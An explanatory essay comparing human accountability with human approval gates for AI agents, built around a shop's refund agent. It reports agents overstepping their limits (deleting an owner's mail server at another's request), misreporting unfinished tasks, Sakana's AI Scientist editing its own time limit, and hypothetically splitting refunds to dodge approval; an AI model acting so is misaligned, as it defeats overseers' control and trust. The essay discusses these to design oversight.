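# Human accountability and humans in the loop as principles for AI

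## What the two principles say

Human accountability and human in the loop are principles for keeping people in charge of artificial intelligence (AI). Human accountability requires identified people or organisations to explain and bear consequences for an AI system's design, use and effects. Human in the loop requires a person to approve an AI system's action before it takes effect. Companies and governments often recommend both in the same document, and some treat approval as if it were accountability.

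Suppose an online shop hands its refunds to an AI agent. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out several actions towards a goal, using tools such as browsers, files or payment systems. DeepL, best known for machine translation, already offers an agent that reads a customer's request, finds the subscription in the account system, compares the dates with the refund policy and starts the refund in the billing system. The business can have the agent pause before starting the refund and show an employee a summary to approve, or let it finish without approval.

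The human-in-the-loop principle would require the shop to switch on the pause, so that no money moves until an employee approves. The pause is an approval gate, a point where the system must stop until a person approves.

Under human accountability, the shop could let the agent issue refunds without pausing for approval, but it would have to know who chose the agent, who wrote the policy it applies, who reviews the results, and who must answer to the board if the agent spends three weeks refunding the wrong orders. Having an employee click "approve" on each refund doesn't settle any of this, and a manager who can answer for all of it may never see a refund before the money goes out.

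### Who answers, and to whom

Responsibility means having a task, such as keeping the shop's refund policy up to date. Accountability means having to explain how the task went and face consequences. Liability is narrower. It is a legal duty to compensate for harm or be penalized for it. The three can fall on different parties. If the policy file is out of date and the agent wrongly refuses refunds, the employee who was supposed to update the file is responsible, the head of customer service may have to explain the losses to the board, and the company may owe the customers money.

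The most useful account of accountability comes from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which is about the institutions of the European Union, Mark Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He proposed using it only for a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

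Bovens deliberately chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions." An ombudsman in many countries cannot punish anyone but can be very effective in getting people redress, and a humiliating appearance before television cameras may hurt an official more than a fine. Consequences must be possible, even if none follow in a given case, because otherwise, he argued, an actor is merely providing information.

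The definition excludes much of what people call accountability. The shop is being transparent if it publishes a page about how its refund agent works, and it is inviting participation if it consults customers before launch. It becomes accountable when a forum can demand an explanation and act if the explanation is poor. For public institutions, Bovens listed five kinds of forum: political bodies, courts, auditors and inspectors, professional peers, and interest groups or other stakeholders. They apply different standards. An auditor would ask whether the shop's refunds were proper, while a court would ask whether the shop had met its legal duties to a customer.

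Finding the right actor can be harder than finding the forum. Bovens discusses this as the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who did what. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, which courts often do because they then don't have to identify individuals. It can hold the person at the top responsible, or treat any member as answerable for the whole group, which Bovens thought hard to reconcile with modern moral intuitions. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution. He considered this the fairest option, but for a refund agent it would mean separating the contributions of the engineer who connected the billing system, the clerk who wrote an ambiguous policy and the firm that trained the model.

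Those people also did their work at different times. The AI lifecycle runs from design, data collection and training through testing, release, use and monitoring to retirement. The developer, which builds the system, controls most of the early stages, and the deployer, which puts it to use (here the shop), controls most of the later ones. A wrong refund in March may result from a training decision two years earlier, or from a policy change in February that nobody passed on to the agent. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, therefore teaches accountability as an "end-to-end governing principle" for AI projects.

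### Where the person stands

In Bovens's sense of accountability, actors explain their conduct after the fact. He distinguished this from control, which also includes orders, incentives and rules that steer conduct beforehand. An approval gate is this kind of advance control. The two overlap somewhat, since people who expect questions later behave differently now, and Bovens counted a forum's veto among the possible consequences of accountability. An agent that submits a refund for approval even looks a little like an actor before a forum. But Bovens defined an actor as a person or an organisation, and when an employee approves a refund, the manager who put the agent to work has not justified anything.

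The debate over autonomous weapons produced an early set of definitions for the positions a person can take in a process. In its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch described human-in-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force only with a human command. Human-on-the-loop weapons act under the oversight of an operator who can override them. Human-out-of-the-loop weapons, which many writers now call "off the loop", act without any human input.

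The same positions apply to the shop. With an employee in the loop, the agent waits for approval before paying a refund. With an employee on the loop, the agent pays at once while the employee watches and can halt it. If the employee goes to lunch, only the second agent still pays refunds. Human Rights Watch's caution also applies here: when supervision is very limited, a system with a human on the loop effectively has the human out of the loop.

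Human oversight is the general term for people monitoring, correcting or stopping an AI system, and approval is one form of it. The European Commission's page on its ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI lists in-the-loop, on-the-loop and "in-command" approaches as ways to provide oversight. According to the law firm Kramer Levin, the guidelines define human in the loop as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle of a system, and describe this as often neither possible nor desirable. Being able to intervene is weaker than having to approve. An employee who could stop any refund, but need not approve it, would meet the guidelines' definition and still fail the lunch test.

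The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes four levels of human involvement. A person may approve every action, approve significant steps while working alongside the agent, give approval only at critical steps or when something fails, or only observe, perhaps with an audit afterwards.

One system can operate at several levels at once. Dayos, an automation company whose case IMDA reports, sorts its internal IT requests by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, with no engineer in the loop, though a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as repairs to the links between software systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and a qualified engineer must sign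 off before anything changes. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. A company may therefore put a human in the loop for some of a system's actions and not others. Our shop could demand approval only for refunds above $200.

Whether a human is in the loop also depends on how the task is defined. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) use the example of a lift. If the task is moving the car to a requested floor, no human has been in the loop since lift operators disappeared, but if it includes choosing the floor, the passenger is in the loop on every ride. The paper defines a human in the loop as an individual involved in a single decision, because lawmakers tend to think that way, but it also calls this definition misleading. The definition obscures the role of the people who design the system, select its data, act on its conclusions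 and evaluate it later. Human accountability, applied across the lifecycle, is supposed to reach these people.

### Loose uses of "human in the loop"

Outside the specialist literature, "human in the loop" often means little more than supervision. Accountants use the phrase constantly, and Accounting Today's *AI in accounting* quotes several of them on what they mean by it. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG said that AI assistants "aren't left to operate entirely on their own" and that everyone in the firm serves as a human in the loop. OJ Laos of the accounting firm Armanino counted every user, developer and trainer, and compared the phrase to calling a product "all natural". His colleague Carmel Wynkoop described software that reconciles bank statements, creates a journal entry and could post it, after which a person checks the work. If the software has already posted the entry, that person is reviewing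 an entry that nobody approved.

Others in the same article meant that a person must approve the AI's work before it is used. RSM requires a human to review and approve everything it sends to clients. Fieldguide, which makes audit software, has its program wait until the user accepts or rejects a suggestion. Technology companies can use the term as loosely as some of the accountants do. Stryker's IBM explainer, *What is human-in-the-loop?*, requires only that humans take part "at some point in the AI workflow". Microsoft's training page *Implement the accountability principle* suggests keeping experts "in the loop" by reporting to them and involving them in decisions about implementation.

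People also make the opposite mistake of treating approval as if it were accountability. In May 2026 the Singaporean politician Sylvia Lim asked in parliament how the government would ensure "meaningful human accountability" for AI agents that deal with the public. The digital ministry's written reply, MDDI (2026), was largely about approval: organisations should require human review before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and should identify the checkpoints that need it. The reply also covered telling users that they are dealing with an agent, but not who would have to answer if one caused harm. IMDA's framework, on which the ministry relied, does allocate responsibilities among leaders, product teams, security teams, users and outside suppliers, and it covers approval checkpoints separately.

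From here on, "a human in the loop" means that an action waits for a person's approval. If any supervision counted, every company with an accountable manager would have a human in the loop, and there would be nothing to compare. Careless approval still counts, because how well approval works is a matter for evidence and the definition shouldn't settle it in advance. Crootof and colleagues also count rubber-stamping, although they note that other scholars require "meaningful" involvement.

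### Four combinations

Under the strict sense, neither principle implies the other, so the shop can adopt both, just one, or neither.

| | A person approves each refund | No one approves each refund |
|---|---|---|
| An identified person answers for the agent | The head of customer service answers to the board for the agent's results. An employee approves every refund before it goes out. | The head of customer service answers to the board for the agent's results. The agent pays at once, and an auditor samples the payments each month. |
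| No identified person answers for the agent | Temporary staff click "approve" through a shared login. The manager who set up the agent has left, and nobody has taken over. | The agent pays at once. The manager who set it up has left, and nobody has taken over. |

A court might still make the shop pay for errors in the lower row. That would meet only part of Bovens's definition, because the shop would face a consequence but no one could explain the conduct.

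Real companies fall in the upper row. PwC Singapore, another of IMDA's cases, uses three coordinated agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use of the application, and specialists must check and approve each draft before anyone relies on it. Botkeeper, which sells bookkeeping software, moved from approval to accountability without approval. Its founder, Enrico Palmerino, told Accounting Today that staff at first reviewed every recommendation the company's AI made, then only transactions where the software's confidence was below 99%, and finally none. According to the article, Botkeeper still has human accountability, but the evidence given is a list of guardrails on the software, not a person who answers for errors.

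Fortune (2026) gives a scenario for the cell with neither. A user tells an agent to find a shirt but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, yet nothing in them connects the charge to the task. This is the problem of many hands again, now across three companies, because nobody approved the purchase and each company has a record only of its own part.

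People are most likely to doubt that approval can exist without accountability, because the approver seems the obvious person to answer for the decision. Often the approver does get the blame. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, a 2025 paper on how such arrangements fail, warns of human "scapegoating", since the failures are often outside the human's control. One of the shop's temporary staff could explain why she clicked "approve", but not why the agent proposed the refund or who had decided to rely on the agent.

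## What human accountability across the lifecycle requires

People other than the approver have to answer for choosing the agent, connecting it to the billing system and leaving it switched on for two years. They do much of this work before the first customer writes in. Accountability across the lifecycle largely means assigning these jobs to specific people and having them keep records, because without records a manager asked about an old choice can't explain much.

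### Before release

The shop should name an owner before it buys or builds an agent, because the first decision someone may have to answer for is whether to use one. The owner writes down what the agent is for (such as refunds on ordinary orders) and what it must leave to people (such as claims that a product injured someone).

Before launch, the shop also needs to work out who the agent could harm, test it, and decide whether to release it. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out an early and detailed procedure for this. At the time, outside researchers were auditing AI systems that companies had already released, often with access only to the outputs. Raji and her co-authors, nearly all of whom worked at Google, wanted a company's own staff, who could see the training data, to do the audit before launch, while the design could still be changed. The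 procedure borrows from aerospace, finance and medicine. For example, US law requires makers of medical devices to keep a file on how each design developed, and the paper proposes keeping a similar file for algorithms.

The procedure has five stages.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ask what the system is for and whom it might harm | Ethical review, social impact assessment |
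| Mapping | Find out who is building it and how it could fail | Stakeholder map, interviews with engineers, first draft of a failure analysis |
| Artifact collection | Gather the development records and fill any holes | Checklist, descriptions of the data and the model |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Test results, chart of risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's declared principles | Plan for reducing risks, design history file, summary report |

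Raji and colleagues illustrated the audit with two invented projects. One client wants photo booth software that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The worst outcome is an annoyed or excluded customer, perhaps an autistic person whose expression the software misses. The auditors can recommend more varied training data and making the feature opt-in. The other client wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could end in a child's death. Here the audit may lead the company to cancel the project. That possibility matters for accountability because nobody has a real decision to answer for if every review ends in a launch.

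The stakeholder map lists who worked on a project and what each person contributed. The paper calls this "an internal record of individual accountability". It helps with the problem of many hands, and the auditors draw it up while people still remember who did what. The design history file should likewise let a reader reconstruct the key decisions. For the release decision, it should record who made it, what evidence they had seen and which risks they accepted.

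The main weakness of internal audit is that the auditors work for the company. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that this makes independence difficult, warn that audits could turn into reputation management, and treat internal audit as only one part of a wider system of checks. An internal audit team can be a forum to which engineers answer, but the company still needs to answer to someone outside it.

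### After release

The 2020 procedure mostly ends at launch. That suits a smile detector better than an agent that chooses its own steps, and newer work focuses more on what happens while an agent is running.

An owner starts by limiting what the agent may do. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) lists four things to write down before an agent begins: its purposes, the boundaries of its authority, the considerations it should weigh when the rules don't cover a case, and the conditions under which it must hand over to a person. Our shop might let the agent pay refunds of up to $200 on orders less than 60 days old, tell it to favour the customer when delivery records conflict, and have it hand over to an employee if the number of refunds in a day reaches twice the usual level. The handover conditions combine human accountability with having a human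 in the loop, because the owner decides in advance which cases will wait for approval.

Written limits achieve little unless something enforces them. If the $200 limit exists only in the agent's instructions, a persistent customer may talk it into paying more. A cap in the billing system blocks larger payments even if the agent approves them.

The owner also needs logs. Raji's audit examines a whole system, whereas *AUDITA* (2026) describes a way to audit a single event by tracing its causes through records of what the agents did. The method builds on earlier proposals for agent identifiers, activity logs and certificates that record how much authority a person has given an agent. Such a certificate might have prevented the purchase of the unwanted shirt, because the retailer could have refused an order that carried proof that the user had authorised only a search. The logs also have to be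 usable, since, as Baum and colleagues point out, a million machine-readable justifications are no good if no human can read them.

Monitoring has to cover patterns as well as individual actions. Baum and colleagues imagine a research leader whose AI secretary declines meetings for her. Each refusal has a good reason, but by the end of the week most of the people turned away are students seeking supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She would never have agreed to that, and she couldn't have spotted it from any single refusal. The refund agent could go wrong in the same way, by correctly rejecting late claims that come mostly from places with slow post, and an employee checking refunds one by one might never notice.

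The owner also can't rely on the agent's own account of its work. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that, in tests of deployed agents, one deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge. According to Baum and colleagues, some agents in the same study reported that they had finished tasks when the underlying system showed they had not. The shop should therefore check refunds against the billing system rather than the agent's summaries.

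When something goes wrong, someone must have the power to stop the agent, even at night. That person must also preserve the logs, look for other affected customers and decide when the agent can start again. The shop also has to correct the agent itself, because documenting a mistake doesn't prevent the agent from repeating it.

Customers need a way to get mistakes corrected, including at least a contact other than the agent that refused them. Baum and colleagues argue that people harmed by an agent are entitled to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct why it acted. They add that this entitlement is of little use unless institutions recognise it and people have the resources to exercise it. They identify who owes an explanation but leave open who should pay compensation, and how much. The shop can settle part of this beforehand by giving the person who handles complaints a budget for repaying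 customers.

The last stage is retirement. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the problem of an agent that keeps running with no identifiable owner, perhaps trading stocks through accounts it controls. At the shop, the more likely problem is that the manager who set up the agent leaves and nobody takes over. A departing owner should hand the role to a named successor or shut the agent down. Shutting it down includes revoking its access to the billing system and keeping its records for as long as a customer might dispute a refund.

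### From a named owner to an accountable one

Some companies already have a title for the person in charge of an agent (Microsoft's is "sponsor"), but naming someone doesn't make them accountable. If the shop names its head of customer service, she can only report on other people's decisions unless she has the authority to change the agent's limits, switch it off and refuse a launch that the sales team wants.

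Grote, Parker and Crowston explain in *Taming Artificial Intelligence* why authority and accountability belong together. Control enables people to prevent bad outcomes, and accountability motivates them to do it. The two can be separated when the person in control passes the accountability to someone else, as when a sales director insists on a launch and has a junior analyst sign the form. The analyst must then answer for harm they can't prevent, while the director has less reason to prevent it.

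Grote and colleagues use "control" to include understanding what is happening and being able to predict what comes next. An owner therefore needs time and training as well as the power to give orders. The paper cites earlier research on organisations, which found that accountability causes less stress in people who have more control over their work. That research also found that feeling accountable reduces bias in decisions only when decision-makers understand the bias. These findings suggest that putting more pressure on an untrained owner won't make her better at spotting an agent's mistakes, though the research wasn't about AI.

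She also needs records from outside her department. The developer may hold the test results that would explain a failure, so the shop should secure access to them when it signs the contract.

There must also be a forum that can question her. A board that reviews the agent once a year and looks only at the money saved is a poor forum. Grote and colleagues give the example of Google's image-recognition software, which labelled Black people as gorillas. The company reportedly dealt with this by blocking the category. Outsiders could not tell whether the engineers had been unable to find a better solution or the company had not given them the resources to look. A forum with the power to demand an explanation could have found out.

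Finally, the accountable person must stand to lose something, such as her bonus or her control of the project, if she gives a poor answer. Financial regulators in some countries go further and assign duties to named senior managers.

### The responsibility gap

Suppose the shop has done all of this. At 3 a.m. a fraudster tries a trick that nobody at the company has seen before, and the agent pays him a refund that belongs to a real customer. The head of customer service is asleep. Some people would say that she can't fairly answer for the payment, and their argument runs as follows:

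1. It is fair to hold people accountable only for what they could control and foresee.
2. If no one approves an AI system's action, no one controls it.
3. Therefore no one can fairly answer for an action that no one approved.

If this is right, human accountability requires a human in the loop, and the shop must either restore the approval gate or accept that no one is accountable for some harms.

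Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made the classic case that learning machines create a serious problem for responsibility. He argued that the maker of an ordinary machine transfers control to the user through the operating manual, which specifies what the machine will do. You are responsible if you burn down your house while using a candle properly, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes. But no manual can specify the behaviour of a machine that continues to learn after the sale. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation, and couldn't have designed such errors out, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias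 concluded that society must either give up these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap in which nobody has enough control to be responsible.

Even a refund agent that doesn't learn after deployment raises the same difficulty, because no one can list in advance what it might do in response to every email.

Yet Matthias gives little support to approval as the remedy. In a footnote to his example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist, he calls having a human expert verify each diagnosis the "trivial solution", because if every machine could have an expert beside it, nobody would need the machine. He also thinks supervision is impossible when a machine has better information than its operator or works faster than the operator can follow. So he would accept the first premise but expect the gap to remain for many systems.

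In another footnote, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. Matthias calls this "a different point", but it is a large concession, because the manufacturer controls the sale before the lift does anything unexpected. The decision to install a lift is also under human control and also comes before any unexpected behavior.

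### Control before the action

That concession casts doubt on the second premise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, developed the idea of earlier control into a theory. "Meaningful human control" was already a slogan in the debate over autonomous weapons, and they wanted to define it in a way engineers could use. They denied that being in the loop is enough. A soldier who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is in the loop, but may lack the information or options to control anything that matters.

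Their theory has two necessary conditions. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so that it would behave differently if those were different. Their example of a system that fails this condition is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It did well only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a refund agent that relied on the length of emails might make the right decisions for months because honest customers happened to write longer ones. It would not be tracking the shop's policy, so it might give a refund to a fraudster who wrote a long email.

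The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person in the design or use of the system who understands what it can do and what effects it might have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for it. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but we still hold him responsible because the crash traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would drive.

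On this view the second premise is false as it stands, because the head of customer service did have some control over the 3 a.m. payment. She could have restricted refunds to the card that paid for the order, lowered the limit overnight or closed the service until morning. These measures would have determined whether such a payment could happen and how much it could cost, although none of them would have been a decision about this particular payment.

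Baum and colleagues extend the argument to agents. They argue that approving every step would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and that looking only at overall results catches some harms too late. Much of the control therefore has to come from limits that people set beforehand and revise after inspecting what the agent did. They compare this to a manager delegating to staff by setting goals and constraints and assessing the results. The comparison is imperfect, they say, because a manager can ask an employee "do you see why this matters" and correct a misunderstanding in conversation, while talking to an agent may not change how it behaves next time. An agent also has no professional training or office experience to draw on, so the person in charge has to write down much that a good employee would pick up unprompted.

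Earlier control can also fail, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe one way this happens. Programmers know a weapon's limitations but assume the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets the tracing condition, because no individual has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility, so there is still a gap. The shop would have the same gap if the developer's engineers knew that forged receipts easily fool the agent and the head of customer service did not. She could close it by asking for the test results, but only if she knew to ask and the developer was willing to share them.

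The limits may also fail to bind the agent. Baum and colleagues think current agents do not reliably meet the conditions their theory requires, and conclude that companies should postpone high-risk uses that depend on those conditions. They also worry that agendas, logs and inspection schedules could become "oversight theatre", which satisfies a regulator without changing what the system does. This seems to me the most serious problem with relying on earlier control. When an agent issues small refunds and the billing system enforces a hard cap, the owner's control is real and easy to check. But well-written limits may offer far less control than they appear to over a system that decides whom to investigate for child abuse.

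### Answering without fault

The first premise is also too strong, because people often answer for things they neither controlled nor foresaw. If a cashier gives a customer the wrong change, the shop's owner apologises and makes up the difference, even if she was on holiday and had trained the cashier well. This moral practice doesn't depend on the legal rules about when employers must pay.

Baum and colleagues defend a version of this that they call strict moral answerability, building on earlier work by co-author Maximilian Kiener. Being answerable means owing other people an explanation, which is different from deserving blame. The head of customer service might justify what happened by showing that the limits were sensible and the agent applied them properly. Or she might admit that the limits were inadequate but offer an excuse, such as that nobody could reasonably have known. If she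 has neither, she is open to blame. She owes an answer in every case, if the harm is of a kind her role required her to guard against.

The philosopher David Shoemaker has objected that people can answer only for what they had an opportunity to avoid, and that they have no such opportunity when a harm is unforeseeable. Kiener replies that the opportunity can come earlier. The head of customer service could not have foreseen this trick, but she knew that fraud existed and could have taken precautions against it.

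I find this convincing for explanation but much less so for punishment. Even if she did nothing wrong, it is fair to make her explain the loss to the board and tighten the limits, and to have the company repay the customer, but it would be unfair to dismiss her. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar point about the law, where some forms of liability require only a causal connection but criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and opportunity. The first premise is plausible if "accountable" means liable to blame or punishment, but not if it has Bovens's wider sense, which includes having to explain oneself.

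This leaves some of Matthias's gap open. When a harm was unforeseeable and everyone took proper care, there may be no one to blame, and people who were seriously injured may find an explanation a poor substitute. Some harms may also fall outside everyone's role. Baum and colleagues limit their theory to one person supervising one or more agents. They say it does not yet cover supervision by several people or by an institution, and most companies that use agents will have both.

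Requiring human approval would not necessarily close the remaining gap. If the trick got past every precaution, it might also have fooled a tired employee at 3 a.m. The shop would then have someone to blame, but that person would have been no more able to foresee the fraud than the head of customer service was.

### Many hands

The problem of many hands arises when many people each have a little control, unlike in Matthias's examples, where nobody has enough. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes how an agent's behaviour can combine a developer's standing instructions, a user's request, the model's own output, and what tools and other agents return. Nobody is then accountable in practice, even though everyone involved is formally accountable.

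The usual reply is to divide the duties between developer and deployer. The developer would be responsible for how it trained and tested the system, for warning about known weaknesses, and for providing controls that work. The deployer would be responsible for the purpose it chose, the limits it set, the staff it assigned and the complaints it ignored. Baum and colleagues allocate responsibility for failures in roughly this way. If the shop set careless limits or nobody read the logs, the shop is at fault. If the limits were reasonable and the agent exceeded them, the developer is at fault. Sometimes both are, and neither can reduce its own responsibility by blaming the other, because responsibility "is not a pie" and a larger share for one party doesn't leave less for the rest.

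Dividing duties this way is much better than leaving them vague, but a division that made sense when the shop signed the contract may not make sense a year later. Grote and colleagues note that AI systems can change as people use them, and that developers and users rely on each other to manage problems such as bias in the training data. They therefore recommend that developers and users keep negotiating who controls and answers for what throughout the lifecycle, and share much more information than companies usually do. This advice is sensible, but a small shop may have little success negotiating with a large AI company.

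Dividing accountability between developers and deployers misses some parties. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the main categories in the EU's AI Act often leave out the companies that make the tools agents use. Suppose a parcel-tracking service wrongly lists an order as delivered, and a shop's agent therefore refuses the customer a refund. The developer built a sound agent and the shop set a sensible policy, but the error came from the tracking service, which is neither developer nor deployer.

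Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, prove that in some cases no division among individuals will be satisfactory. They model groups in which people and AI agents influence one another in a loop, and they set four conditions for assigning responsibility fairly:

- People are responsible only for outcomes they helped cause.
- No one's share exceeds what they could have predicted.
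- At least one party has a share that is more than trivial.
- The shares add up to the whole.

Once the agents are autonomous enough, no scheme can meet all four. In a simplified example, if two parties contribute to an outcome and each could have predicted only 40% of it, their shares of accountability add up to at most 80%, which leaves at least 20% assigned to nobody.

The result depends on accepting the conditions. The cap on each person's share is a numerical version of the first premise of the objection, and the requirement that shares add up to a whole treats responsibility as a fixed quantity to be divided, a view that Baum and colleagues reject. Someone who thinks people can be answerable without being at fault, and that two parties can each be fully answerable for the same outcome, can accept the proof and still hold people accountable. The proof does rule out a chart that many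 companies would like, one that always gives each person a share of responsibility matched to what that person could foresee.

Tibebu and Shemtaga see a precedent for a better arrangement in joint and several liability, under which courts can hold several defendants liable together for a single harm. The shop could apply the same idea without waiting for a court. It would refund the customer for the missing parcel, then take up the false delivery record with the tracking company. The customer would not have to work out which of three companies was at fault.

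## What human approval at each step requires

Human approval can stop a wrong refund before anyone loses money, which an audit a month later can't. This only works if the risky refunds reach a person who can recognise them.

### From proposal to decision

An AI agent combines a language model, which interprets the goal and chooses what to do next, with what Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, call an action layer, the software that acts through tools and outside services. An approval gate sits between the two. At the shop, a large refund would pass through it like this:

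1. The agent proposes an action in a form that software can check, such as a refund of $240 to the card that paid for a particular order.
2. A rule decides whether the action needs approval. If the shop's threshold is $200, this one does.
3. The agent pauses. It can work on other requests, but the billing system won't release this payment.
4. An employee reads a summary of the complaint, the order and the relevant policy, then approves, changes or rejects the refund.
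5. The software logs the decision, who made it, when, and what the summary contained.

Small mistakes in the setup can defeat the gate, so the rule has to be stored where the agent can't edit it. Passi and Singh recount that when the company Sakana AI tested its "AI Scientist", a system for automating research, in 2024, some experiments ran past a time limit the researchers had set. The system tried to rewrite the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A refund agent with access to the shop's settings could similarly raise its own $200 threshold.

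The approval should also cover only the action on the screen. If the agent can change the amount or the recipient after the employee clicks, the payment that goes out may not be the one she approved. The approval should expire too, because the customer's bank may reverse the charge between a morning approval and an afternoon payment.

The shop must also decide what happens if nobody answers or the employee rejects the refund. If the payment goes out after an hour without an answer, the employee is only on the loop. If the agent is told only that someone refused a $240 refund, it might propose two refunds of $120, neither of which needs approval.

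The log should keep the summary itself because the board may later ask why the employee approved a bad refund. If the summary left out the delivery record, whoever designed the summary is mostly at fault.

### What counts as a step

"Approve each step" can mean very different amounts of work. Suppose 140 refund requests are waiting, and the agent makes five tool calls for each one: to read the email, find the order, check the delivery, issue or refuse the refund, and reply to the customer.

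| What the employee approves | Approvals needed | What she could catch | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole task: a finished list of refunds, before any money moves | 1 | A total far above the usual level | One wrong refund among many |
| The plan: how the agent intends to handle the requests | 1, plus any changes of plan | A misreading of the refund policy | Departures from the plan |
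| Every tool call | 700 | A wrong amount or account | A pattern across many refunds |

Passi and Singh explain that approval at any single level is not enough, because errors can enter both when the agent turns a goal into a plan and when it turns the plan into actions. They call this the goal-plan-execution gap. Approving a plan guards against a misunderstood goal, but the agent may still carry out a good plan badly.

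This happened in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists were testing how well coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex did ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. By luck, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they went through how the agent had reached its answer, so someone who reviewed only the plan and the final figures would have approved both.

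The laboratory also argued about how much of the method to put in the instructions. With sparse instructions, the agent had to supply more of the method, which exposed its wrong assumptions. With detailed instructions, the laboratory risked doing the scientific thinking for it. Anyone who approves plans faces a similar problem. The plan "Compare movement with the light on and off" is too vague to rule out the shortcut, but a plan that spells out every calculation takes so long to write and read that the agent becomes less useful.

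Checking every action avoids the vagueness but requires far more reading. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute.

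The choice has become harder as agents take on longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task by how long a skilled person would need for it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks, which are largely about software. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months.

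Suppose someone had to approve each piece of a model's work that would take a person five minutes. A one-hour task would need 12 approvals, and a 27-hour task would need 324. If the approver reviewed only the finished result, they would have to judge more than three working days of work at once, and at the limit of the model's time horizon, that work would be a failure half the time.

The exact figures are uncertain. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) is a reanalysis of METR's data. It found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. That would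 turn 27 hours into 12 or 62, and even 12 hours would mean 144 five-minute approvals.

A more serious objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates derived from METR's measure with data on how agents perform inside AI companies. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the estimated task length is 33 times that of the tasks agents manage at OpenAI. If he is right, agents go wrong much earlier in real projects than the benchmark suggests. That would strengthen the case for having someone approve the work partway through, since a check at the end would come long after the first mistake.

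### What the approver needs

When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent would ask permission before taking consequential actions and they could interrupt it at any time. Passi and Singh reply that a pause button doesn't help people who can't tell what the agent has done or when they need to stop it. They set out four conditions for effective oversight. For an employee approving refunds, these would be:

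- Knowledge. She understands the refund policy and the agent's weaknesses, such as being easily fooled by forged receipts.
- Observation. She can see the receipt and the delivery record, as well as the agent's summary of them.
- Control. She can change or reject a refund, and can require approval for every later claim that relies on a receipt.
- Timely intervention. She can act before the money leaves, and has enough time to look properly.

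The last condition depends on the other three. An employee who can reject a refund but cannot see that the receipt is forged will reject the wrong ones. Yet in the agents that Passi and Singh observed, builders mostly provided ways to intervene, and sometimes control, but neglected knowledge and observation. This is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

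*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues, drawing on research in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, that people can intervene only if they understand when action is needed and have the power to take it. Otherwise, oversight can create an illusion of control, and the approver may become what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure they had little control over.

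Another laboratory case shows how hard observation can be. An agent had to label the moments when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the graph looks plausible, but each label may describe the wrong moment.

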